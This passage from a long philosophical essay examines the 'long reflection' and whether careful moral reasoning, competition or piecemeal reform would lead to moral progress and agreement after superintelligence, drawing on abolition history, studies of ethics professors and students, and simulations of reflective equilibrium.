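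This reply is only partly right. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, which defends giving great moral weight to the far future, notes that supporters of the long reflection do propose delaying the radical enhancement of human beings. That is much narrower than a freeze, but somebody would still have to enforce it. Forethought lists the first immortal beings as a possible cause of lock-in, so if researchers could halt ageing within a century, a cautious society would want to think before allowing it. It would have to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding any treatment that let people live past 120, and maintain that ban for centuries even though billions of people did not want to die.

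A better defence would guard only against changes that nobody could undo, and allow those that are merely expensive to undo. For example, a society might withhold the most dangerous tenth of technologies until two-thirds of humanity voted to release them. The line is hard to draw, because with enough money and cooperation people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Still, Hanson's argument is much stronger against a long, general pause than against a short delay in launching probes to other stars, which only a few governments or companies could launch at first.

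The disagreement is partly about how bad a future shaped by competition would be. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a fiercely competitive economy of copied human minds, some of which exist only for the length of a short task. Many readers take it as a warning. Hanson has said that such a world would contain much that he values, probably more than the present one does, and that he is not very confident that rules adopted after a long reflection would improve it.

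### What keeps thinking honest

Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries more about what a pause would do to people's reasoning than about who would enforce it. Larks wrote the post to find fault with the plan. Larks grants that MacAskill never clearly ruled out economic growth during the long reflection, but thinks future generations could easily read the plan as ruling it out.

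A tribe that deceives itself about where the game has gone will starve, and a firm that misjudges its customers will lose money. Larks claims that hunting and trade train people to follow a chain of reasoning and to drop beliefs that have failed, and that they give status to those who can do this. Larks doesn't claim that these activities reveal moral truths, but moral philosophers rely on the same habits, even if they never build anything themselves.

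Ideas can spread because people have examined them, or because they help those who hold them to survive and prosper. They can also spread for bad reasons: they are fun to believe, make believers look good, or come with a penalty for doubters. With little war, no settlement of space and a cap on population, survival and prosperity would do little to select among ideas. People would still examine ideas on purpose, but Larks fears that ideas would spread mainly for the bad reasons.

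As an example, Larks argues that "woke" ideas became more entrenched in universities than in private business because most employers care far more about productivity than about beliefs, while academics depend on the good opinion of their peers. Readers can accept the general point about peer approval without sharing this view of campus politics. A long reflection would be something like a university of ten billion people who all depend on their peers' approval, with no outside employers who care more about productivity than about beliefs.

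The end of growth would do further damage. While an economy is growing, most people can get ahead without taking anything from others. Once it stops growing, one group's gain is another's loss, and people put their effort into political manoeuvring, where moral arguments help them win. Each group would then produce moral philosophy to justify what it had already decided, that it deserves more.

MacAskill had offered a partial remedy in *What We Owe the Future*. If people can migrate fairly freely, where they move is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. Larks likes this idea but sees two problems. First, a society can be pleasant because it lives off its neighbours. Suppose one country raises many children, and another raises none and is slightly happier for it. Young people keep moving to the childless country, so it looks like the better society, although it would die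 out without the other. Second, MacAskill also wanted to stop any single culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly by limiting how populous a country may become. The United States and its allies might already be near such a limit. They would then have to stop immigration, and migration would no longer provide evidence about the places where most people want to go.

Other critics also worry about reasoning that is never tested against experience. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) suggests that moral philosophy may need real situations to work. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* points out that every step in an argument might be wrong, so a long argument needs checking against experience. If each step were 95% reliable, a fifty-step argument would be sound less than 8% of the time.

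Lukas Gloor, commenting on Larks's post, adds that competition may stop people from adopting values they could never live by under everyday conditions, and that without it their values might become more extreme. Gloor also notes that a safe and comfortable society would have no morally urgent causes, and that much serious altruism comes from desperation about the state of the world. Someone raised in a long reflection might take up ethics as a personal project, like writing a novel. Gloor does not say that this would make the conclusions worse, and thinks that freedom from competition might also make people reflect more carefully.

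Larks is probably right that a debate without consequences can go badly. But competition mostly tests whether a belief is profitable, which is often the wrong test in ethics. A sugar planter could go bankrupt by misjudging the soil, but he could misjudge the moral standing of the people working it and still be rich for life.

Severe competition may also narrow people's sympathies. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel secure, and to withdraw it when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack. If they are right, the pressures of war that Larks says reward clear thinking about the physical world would make moral thinking worse. Larks's historical example, Japan's two centuries of near-isolation under the Tokugawa shoguns, is also inconclusive. Larks knows of no great advance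 that came from it, but the period brought a long peace, wide literacy and some original mathematics.

### Markets and piecemeal reform

Critics of planned reflection still need some account of how society should handle superintelligence. A reader named Simon offered one in a comment on the forum version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), an essay about viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future. Simon proposed that governments make sure there is more than one superintelligence, so that nobody has a monopoly, tax activities that harm others, and leave the rest to markets. Designing competition law and taxes that still work after superintelligence would be difficult, but the task is well defined and doesn't require agreement on what a good future looks like.

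Simon based this on two theorems of welfare economics. An outcome is efficient, in the economists' sense, if nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. According to the first theorem, a competitive market reaches an efficient outcome if there are no market failures, such as monopoly or pollution. Simon took this to mean that markets maximise social welfare. Ord, in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his forum posts, calls this a widely held misconception. A world where one person does wonderfully and eight billion are miserable can be efficient, as long as helping the eight billion would make that one person worse off. According to the second theorem, a market can reach any efficient outcome, including the best, if the government first transfers wealth in the right way. But Ord says that most of the improvement then often comes from the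 transfer.

Simon agreed that redistribution mattered and restated the proposal as a hypothesis that existing institutions, which already correct markets for monopoly, harm and inequality, may grow along with the economy. This seems a sensible place to start, but it leaves open what counts as a harm. Suppose a digital worker runs for four minutes, earns its owner one cent, and is then deleted. A two-cent tax on each deletion would end the practice, and without a tax it would continue. The market would adjust to either policy, so legislators couldn't use prices to decide whether deletion wrongs anyone. They would have to settle that before setting the tax.

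In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the broader hope behind such proposals, which is that people looking after their own interests might bring about a great future without anyone aiming at it. The growth of wealth is an encouraging precedent. Hardly anyone in history tried to make the whole world rich, yet it is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because people trading for their own benefit often benefit each other.

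The hope would be reasonable if the value of the future were the total wellbeing in it, and if people who had a truly good experience came into direct contact with its goodness and so tended to recognise it. Everyone would then seek out much the same excellent experiences. Even so, the best experiences might be so alien that nobody now alive could have them and remain the same person, much as a bat could not find out what it is like to be human and remain a bat. Self-interest would give people little reason to create beings who could have those experiences, or to create happy lives that bring them no benefit. It would also give them some reason to create miserable lives that benefit them.

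In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper advised reformers to fight the most urgent evils of their time instead of pursuing an ideal society. People can agree that hunger is bad without agreeing on what a perfect society would be. They can also see when a small reform fails and withdraw it. Someone who remakes a whole society at once cannot tell which change caused a problem, and will be tempted to silence those who complain. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a similar ideal, "protopia", a society that keeps getting slightly better.

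MacAskill replies in the viatopia essay, published by Forethought, that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that this approach gives no way to rank them. Governments might speed AI up to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down to give people time to become wiser and more secure. Reformers who deal only with urgent, visible problems may choose faster cures and neglect the long-term risk.

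This is a little unfair to Popper, whose reformer does rank problems by how much suffering they cause. Simon also asked MacAskill for cases where the two approaches recommend different actions, since piecemeal reformers also want abundance, security and the ability to avoid war. The approaches differ most clearly on irreversible steps. Popper's method works because people can notice a mistake and correct it. If the first division of the galaxies is final, they will have no chance to apply what they learn from getting it wrong.

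### How Britain ended slavery

Britain's abolition of slavery is a good test of these claims, because historians and philosophers have studied it closely and nearly everyone now counts it as progress. Argument, protest by those wronged, honour and economic interest all played some part.

In the early 1740s, an employer in New Jersey told a young Quaker clerk, John Woolman, to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, felt uneasy, and spent much of the next thirty years persuading other Quakers to give up slaveholding. In 1776 the main Quaker body in Philadelphia forbade its members to own slaves. Nine of the twelve men who formed a committee against the slave trade in London in 1787 were Quakers.

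Philip Kitcher, who discusses Woolman in *The Ethical Project* (2011), doubts that such people simply perceive a moral fact that others have missed. He sees ethics as something humans invented to help them live together, and moral progress as solving the problems that arise when people fail to respond to one another's needs. On either account, Woolman's case poses a problem for the view that only competition improves morals, because he had nothing to gain and his main method was conversation.

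The argument soon reached a wide public. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the slave trade, with about 390,000 names, and by one estimate 300,000 people had stopped buying West Indian sugar. One of the most widely read authors, Olaudah Equiano, had been enslaved as a child. So even the campaign of persuasion relied partly on testimony from people who had been enslaved.

Elizabeth Anderson, in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), doubts that argument alone could have ended slavery. People with power over others easily mistake what suits them for what is right, and they seldom have to listen to anyone who would correct them. Slaveholders had their own arguments, including biblical ones. Resistance was harder to ignore. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, and the country became independent as Haiti in 1804.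 At Christmas 1831, as many as 60,000 rebelled in Jamaica. The authorities executed more than 300 of them, but some twenty months later Parliament passed the act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. By then its members had to consider whether slavery could be sustained, as well as whether it was wrong.

Anderson also treats emancipation as an experiment in living that taught people things they could not have worked out beforehand. Planters had predicted violence and ruin, while some abolitionists had promised that free workers would grow more sugar. The predicted massacres did not happen, but Jamaican sugar production fell sharply, partly because many freed people preferred to farm for themselves. Neither side had predicted this outcome accurately, which supports the critics who want moral ideas tested in practice.

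In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah asks why abolition happened when it did, given that people had long known the main arguments for it. He answers that slavery came to seem dishonourable, as did duelling and the binding of women's feet in China. British workers felt that slavery insulted everyone who worked with their hands, and many Britons felt that it shamed the nation. Concern for honour could move people who already agreed that slavery was wrong but had done nothing about it.

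The role of self-interest is the most disputed. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that Britain gave up slavery once it had become less useful to British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament banned it in 1807. Profit also does not easily explain why Britain then spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trading, at a cost that Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated at nearly 2% of national income a year. But self-interest did shape how abolition happened. In 1806 campaigners got a large part of the trade banned by presenting the measure as a way to hurt France and its allies, and in 1833 Parliament granted slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the freed people nothing.

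Neither planned reflection nor economic competition ended slavery. Planters competed for about two centuries, and the main effect was that they produced sugar more efficiently. The Quakers came closest to what supporters of reflection have in mind, since they examined their own conduct and made sacrifices to change it, but they were few and took decades to do it. They recognized that slavery was wrong long before most people had any practical reason to care, and they needed protest and public shame to get it abolished.

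Kitcher's own conclusion partly supports planned reflection. *Moral Progress* (2021) describes past advances as slow, painful and dependent on luck, and proposes that societies make future ones less so. They would set up regular ways to hear complaints from people who suffer under a practice, and discuss these complaints with everyone affected. This kind of planned reflection would begin with grievances instead of theories.

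### Why past progress may not continue

Even if practice and competition produced the moral progress of recent centuries, they may not produce much more. Dai finds it mysterious that humans have made any moral progress, and relying on a process nobody understands is risky. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill question both how much progress there has been and whether its causes will last.

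People today judge the past by values they inherited from it. Whatever values history had produced, the people who held them would see a long trend toward those values. The fact that earlier changes moved toward modern values is therefore poor evidence that those changes were improvements, though this doesn't show that modern values are wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations for the spread of liberal values, none of which gives much reason to expect more progress. The spread may have been a single wave of change that could have turned out differently, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill similarly claims that abolition might well not have happened. Or liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial and post-industrial economies, in which case they could lose their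 advantage once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have become more alike because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely.

The Mormon ban on polygamy is an example of agreement under pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church for much of the nineteenth century, and the US federal government pressed the church hard to end it. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that members should stop practicing polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. In Forethought's account, the revelation was convenient, but the later disapproval seems sincere. If an equally powerful government had favored polygamy, Mormons might have come to approve of it just as sincerely.

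Many other changes happened in a similar way. Britain pressed other countries to give up slave trading, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. Few people regret these results. But conquerors have also spread religions this way, and those religions cannot all be true. This is a serious problem for the view that competition improves morals. Competition between states favours the values of the strongest state, and those values may have little to do with its strength.

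Moral decline is also easy to overlook, partly because the views that would reveal it are often unpopular. Moorhouse and MacAskill show this by judging recent history as a total utilitarian might. The US fertility rate fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. Had it stayed at four or more, over a billion more people might now be living in a rich democracy. Excessive caution has held back nuclear power and new medicines, and mass incarceration causes enormous suffering. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that all of these judgements are disputable, even for a utilitarian. Someone with a different moral view could probably still find other examples of decline.

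### Those who cannot protest

Anderson's account of abolition makes the problem of voiceless beings look worse. If the powerful correct their moral errors mainly when the people they wrong force them to, errors about chickens or future people could last indefinitely. Kitcher's proposal has the same difficulty, since it relies on complaints, which chickens and future people can't make.

People can sometimes win protection for those who can't speak for themselves. In 1822, before it abolished slavery, the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle. Two years later William Wilberforce, the best-known parliamentary opponent of the slave trade, helped found the society that became the RSPCA. People who had learned to care about one group applied the same concern to another, which is how one would hope moral reflection works. But the law mostly stopped things that few respectable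 people wanted to do, such as beating animals in the street. Far more people benefit from factory farming, which came later, than benefited from those practices.

Digital minds could be even harder to speak for than animals. An observer can learn something from a chicken's distress, but anyone who argued on behalf of a contented digital servant would have to contradict the servant itself.

Critics of planned reflection have no good substitute for argument when the victims of a practice can't strike, move away or win a war. A new technology might happen to end the practice, but otherwise someone else has to be persuaded to care. It therefore matters whether moral arguments can change what people do when nobody is forcing them.

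### Ethics professors and ethics classes

If moral reflection improves conduct, we might expect people who do it for a living to behave better than others. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields on eight topics, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother. They also checked some of the answers against behaviour, for example by looking at voting records and by sending emails that appeared to come from students to see who would reply.

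The ethicists had stricter opinions on some matters. About 60% of them thought it morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight matters. In an earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel found that academic libraries were missing a larger share of their specialised ethics books than of comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

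Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was eating meat, which they judged more strictly and reported doing less.

These surveys cannot show how reflection changes a given person. People who struggle to behave well may be drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. The comparison groups were also professors, who may have done plenty of moral thinking. Still, if years of careful thought about ethics had a large effect on everyday conduct, it should probably have shown up in more than one of the eight areas.

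Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided the first problem with an experiment reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes discussing the topic in a small group. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students.

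Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the control group it stayed at 52%. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The researchers also gave out food vouchers as a second measure of behaviour, but few students used them and no effect was detectable.

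The same researchers reported a second study, of 730 students, in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021). All of the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also saw a film with footage of factory farms. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while it stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken part. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions, but meat purchases possibly fell more among those who saw it, so the footage may explain part of the result. This study is also weaker evidence than the first because the researchers did not assign students to the comparison group at random.

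It is less certain how long such effects last. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante ran a randomised trial in which college students heard a 50-minute talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. In a follow-up published in 2023, they reported that the share of the students' meals containing meat had fallen by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a return to old habits over three years. The talk was mainly factual and appealed partly to the students' own health, so the trial is weaker evidence about the effects of moral argument than about those of information.

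The findings from the ethics classes and the surveys of professors can be reconciled. A student who has never considered the case against factory farming may act differently after one good discussion, while a professor has heard the arguments many times and has already decided how much to do about them. If so, the first hour of reflection may change behaviour more than the thousandth, which would favour having many people reflect a little over having a few people reflect for centuries.

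The effect on the students was also modest. After the classes, more than 40% of their larger purchases still contained meat, even though choosing a different lunch would have been only a tiny sacrifice. The owner of a poultry company, or of ten million digital workers, would have far more to lose by being convinced.

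## Whether people who reflect well would come to agree

The students who bought less meat after an ethics class had all briefly discussed much the same argument. Supporters of collective reflection are counting on a far more ambitious outcome, in which people with different religions, politics and temperaments follow arguments wherever they lead, perhaps for centuries and with superintelligent help, and most arrive at the same, correct moral view.

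Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls this kind of agreement "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". It is widespread if most people with power come to share a view, accurate if that view is right about what makes the future good, and motivational if they want to act on it. Motivation is a separate requirement because someone can accept that a thing is right and still not do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether such convergence would happen under reasonably good conditions, in which humanity has survived and nobody has already locked in a poor outcome.

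If reflection reliably led to the right view, it would matter much less who did the reflecting. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future. But people can agree on the wrong view. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, considers the possibility that all civilisations end up with the values that best serve economic or technological power. They might then agree that running a digital worker for four minutes and deleting it is simply efficient.

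### Why people might agree

Much of what looks like moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects families to pressure the sick and the other does not. Good enough evidence about what happens after legalisation would end their dispute. Other disagreements come from errors of reasoning that people would admit once somebody pointed them out, such as forgetting a principle they hold whenever it is inconvenient.

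Superintelligent advisers could remove most mistakes of both kinds. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), speculates that philosophy has made so little progress because human brains are barely capable of it, and compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each starting from a different point and lasting millions of subjective years. They also think it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human.

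People might also come to agree because the arguments for the right view are better than the arguments for the others. Mathematicians from very different cultures accept the same proofs, although evolution did not shape anyone to do number theory. If moral reasons are as compelling as proofs, people's starting points will not matter much in the end. The philosopher Michael Smith thinks that what people have reason to do, in morality and elsewhere, depends on what they would all want if they were fully rational, and he has some confidence that they would all want the same things.

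Experience could also lead people to agree, if those who have a truly good experience tend to recognise that it is good. *Should we expect moral convergence?* describes this view as appealing but "almost certainly wrong", and adds that even if it is right, people who did not explore enough could miss nearly all possible value. For example, some unusual state of matter might support experiences a hundred times better than any others, but people might never try it.

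Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, object that people who work on AI alignment often assume that people who reflect well would come to agree. They call this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They would instead assume that moral disagreement is permanent, partly because many disagreements seem to survive more education, information and time to think.

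That is good evidence that ordinary schooling and debate do not produce agreement, but weaker evidence about reflection with superintelligent help, because nobody has yet reflected with an adviser who could find every factual error in their view. It would be easier to judge whether people would come to agree if their views had already begun to converge as they learned more.

### Agreement that may not last

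People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is poor evidence of shared values, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. The agreement, like that between rival theories of wellbeing, may end once people can get exactly what they want.

People have also done very little moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If the walkers instead wander at random, the expected distance between any two of them grows with the square root of time, so people who reflect for a hundred times as long would end up about ten times as far apart on average.

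This comparison assumes that the ground is flat. If the walkers were in a valley and all preferred to go downhill, they would get closer together however widely they had scattered at first. So the comparison explains why present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, but it can't show that people's views will diverge. That depends on whether anything draws them towards the same view.

Technology will give people more ways to diverge in their values. Some may remain biologically human while others upload their minds and edit them in many different ways, and people may consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. It is not clear that values are converging even now. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) that over four decades Western countries had moved further from the rest of the world on issues such as divorce,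 homosexuality and euthanasia. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite this result but have not vetted it.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is correct, because there would then be moral truths for everyone to find. But a truth can exist without anyone being able to find it, just as no amount of reflection will reveal how many dinosaurs were alive on a particular morning.

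The right moral view might also seem very strange to us, because nothing guarantees that moral truth fits human preferences. *Should we expect moral convergence?* points out that intelligence might have developed in bees, lobsters or tigers instead, and that each would probably have had quite different preferences. It would be lucky if human preferences were close enough to the truth to lead us to it.

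Moorhouse and MacAskill worry mainly that people would not want to act on such a truth, but it could also be hard to recognise. Suppose that the ideal future contains no humans, only a vast number of simple minds in a state that no human can imagine. Most people would treat a moral theory with this implication as refuted. Philosophers test theories against intuitions about cases in much the same way, so they too may reject the truth because it is alien. An AI trained to respect those intuitions could do the same, and its users would think it had judged well.

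Realists can answer that people have accepted very strange conclusions in physics. But physicists were forced to by experiments, which moral philosophers don't have. The hopeful version of realism therefore requires both that moral truths exist and that careful thinkers, or people who have had the right experiences, can recognise them even if they at first found them absurd.

### If there are none

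Antirealists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. On the simplest version Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, one outcome is better than another for a person if and only if that person prefers it. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that everyone else came to share one's own current preferences, which is unlikely.

A more plausible version appeals to the preferences someone would have after an idealising process, such as learning all the relevant facts and removing contradictions. On this version, people can be wrong about what they value, and their idealised selves might agree with each other. The philosopher David Sobel accepts a view of this kind but, unlike Smith, thinks convergence is unlikely.

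Convergence is guaranteed only if there is one correct way for everyone to idealise their values. But most antirealists came to that view because they doubt that the world contains standards of correctness for values. They therefore have little reason to believe in a correct way of idealising values, or to follow it when they would prefer another. If each person's preferences determine how they idealise their values instead, people who start with different preferences may do it differently.

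Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even remarkable agreement would not be enough. Suppose Anna and Ben both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They have to decide how to use the energy of one star. Anna thinks the best experience is a steady bliss that needs only a tiny mind, and the star could power a trillion such minds. Ben thinks the best experience is the joy of understanding something beautiful, which requires a mind a million times larger, so the star could power only a million.

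If Anna considers one of Ben's large minds worth a thousand tiny ones, she will think his plan achieves only 0.1% of the value of hers. If Ben considers it worth a billion tiny ones, he will think her plan achieves only 0.1% of the value of his. Although they share a moral theory that most people reject, each thinks the other's plan would waste nearly all the achievable value. These numbers are invented but consistent with the theory.

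Anna and Ben might also disagree about which physical structures can be happy. Ben might think a mind running on ordinary computer chips feels nothing. Some of this dispute could be factual, and AI might settle it by explaining how consciousness works. But if antirealism is true, no fact about the two experiences determines how many moments of bliss are worth one moment of understanding. Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, hearing music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. Anna and Ben therefore can't compare the happiness of two minds by measuring how much of a shared quality each has.

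Antirealists could try to measure how strongly each mind is drawn to its experience, which would give them a common aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that many people value experiences they are not otherwise drawn to, such as ones that take them out of their comfort zone, and that a being might crave an experience without thinking it valuable.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call open choices like these "free parameters". Anyone who is not a classical utilitarian faces many more, such as which theory of wellbeing to accept, whether beauty or nature matters for its own sake, and how quickly additional goods lose value. Two people with an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of twenty such questions would agree on all twenty only about 12% of the time.

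How much these disagreements matter depends on how much value each one loses. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best experiences are much better than nearly all others that use the same resources, so a small difference in taste leads to a huge loss. If many kinds of experience were almost equally good, Ben could regard Anna's choice as only a little disappointing. The argument against convergence therefore relies on the earlier claim that the target is narrow. Someone who rejected that claim could expect plenty of disagreement without worrying much about it.

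Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that after reflection they would still want other people to get what they want, especially people who are now similar to them. That would make exact agreement less important. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend forever. The people who emerge from a very long reflection may have little in common with one another or with the people who began it.

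### What coherence can do by itself

Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles fit their judgements about particular cases. Suppose someone thinks that a judge must not execute an innocent person to save five hostages from a mob, and that nobody may push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. But they also think that a bystander may divert the trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. The first two judgements fit the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one, but the third contradicts it. This person can change their mind about diverting the trolley or look for a different principle. Two people who choose differently may still disagree when they finish reflecting.

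Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated this process with ten agents. Each agent has intuitions about some cases and a rule, which consists of a typical acceptable case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change the rule's typical case or limit. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that every agent would eventually reach an equilibrium of its own.

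The ten agents reached close to ten different equilibria on average unless they had a great deal in common. They converged well only when they shared a starting rule, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features mattered most, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Extra intuitions made agreement less likely, because two agents could resolve each new conflict differently. This gives some reason to doubt that more thought experiments will bring philosophers closer to agreement.

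Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, got a more hopeful result from a different model, in which agents look for a simple theory that accounts for their judgements while changing their original judgements as little as possible. The simulation included 13,000 randomly generated sets of logical relations among seven statements, with two random starting positions for each set. Among the pairs Freivogel compared, the share whose views could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after. But when each member of a pair reached a single equilibrium, the two reached the same one only about a quarter of the time.

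For thirty of these sets, Freivogel also tried every possible starting position (2,186 per set). Those that led to a full equilibrium typically ended in only about 22 different equilibria, so reflection eliminated most positions. But it did not settle any individual question, because for every statement, some starting positions led to an equilibrium that accepted it and others led to one that rejected it.

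In both models the agents never talk to one another and there is no truth for them to discover, so the models can't test realists' hope that good arguments lead different people to the same truth. They are more relevant to antirealism, on which reflection may have little to work with besides facts and coherence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities do agree, it is partly because their members influence one another. That influence could come from good arguments or from the kind of pressure that ended Mormon polygamy.

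### Choosing how to reflect

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the idea that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. Carlsmith had treated something like this as a best guess about ethics, but found it hard to say which idealised version should count. A version of Carlsmith with all the relevant information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines that this being, "galaxy Joe", wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors rather than with happy puppies playing in the grass. The patterns are probably not conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal in terms a human would understand.

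By assumption, Carlsmith would prefer the mirrors if he went through the same process. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that humans cannot see, or he may have become a stranger whose opinion no longer matters. A realist can at least say that one of these is correct. An antirealist cannot check galaxy Joe's values against an independent truth, because the idealised values were supposed to be the standard.

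The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but it regularly turns altruists who read it into egoists. A rule that ideal reflection must include all available information would require an altruist to read it. Before reading it, the altruist would see the change as brainwashing, but afterwards would call it an insight.

People's present preferences may not be a good basis for deciding how they should reflect. People who are torn about ethics are often torn about this too, and some would choose a process that never exposed them to an unwelcome fact. Using the process they would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like telling a group to pick the best voting system by using the best voting system. This test would also rule out few processes, because a thoroughly brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

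The order in which people learn things may also affect the values they reach. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks whether someone who plans to learn all the facts should begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy. Each book changes how the reader understands the next, so even a person with perfect memory might not give every idea the same chance. Two copies of one person could read the same library in different orders and end up with different values.

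AI could at least show how serious this problem is. If someone ran a thousand simulations of their own reflection, each with a different reading order, they could see which conclusions nearly all the simulations reached. Perhaps 990 would oppose factory farming, while the thousand would split evenly over population ethics. The person would then have good reason to trust the conclusion about factory farming more than either view on population ethics, although the simulations would not reveal a bias they all shared. Carlsmith similarly concedes that, although idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, it seems unlikely that many would devote their resources to eating bricks, and none of the plausible ones would want to torture cats.

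### Reflection as a proxy

The same commenter also raises a worry based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people try hard to maximise it. On this view, a process of reflection is only a proxy for what someone truly values. Following its conclusions a little way may be harmless, but reshaping the universe around them could be catastrophic. A teenager may sincerely want to be a doctor because it would make their parents proud, spend ten years training, and hate the job within a month. Someone equally sincere about happiness might convert every galaxy into minds in uniform bliss, leaving nobody able to realise that it was a mistake.

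Another commenter replied that if a person endorses the way they reflected, the values they end up with are their true values. To show how endorsed values and true values could differ, the first commenter imagined asking someone for the prime factors of a number more than 600 digits long. The person soon finds 2 and 7, searches for a hundred years by the best method available without finding any others, and concludes that what remains is prime. The commenter then suggests dividing by a particular enormous number, which works and shows that the conclusion was wrong. Then the commenter hypnotises the person into believing that the factors are 2 and 2. A good process of reflection has to be open to help like the hint and also resist manipulation like the hypnosis.

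The second commenter was an antirealist influenced by David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot supply ultimate aims. This commenter saw a flaw in the comparison. The number has the same factors whichever method someone uses, so a method can fail to find them. But a process of reflection can't fail to find a person's values if it creates them instead of discovering them.

This is a good reply, but in practice people could still commit themselves to a process they would have rejected if they had understood it better. The second commenter admitted to not knowing which process they would endorse, and thought that choosing one was partly a way of finding out who they were. A third participant went further and denied that people already have values that cover unfamiliar situations. On this view, people extend their values as they go, and often nothing determines in advance how they should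 do it. Carlsmith similarly concludes that idealised selves can serve as advisers, but that a person still has to choose which of them to listen to.

The first commenter suggested forbidding any outcome that the people of 2026 would hate, but saw that this, like building AI to enforce today's values, would protect people's bad values along with their good ones.

### How wide the target is

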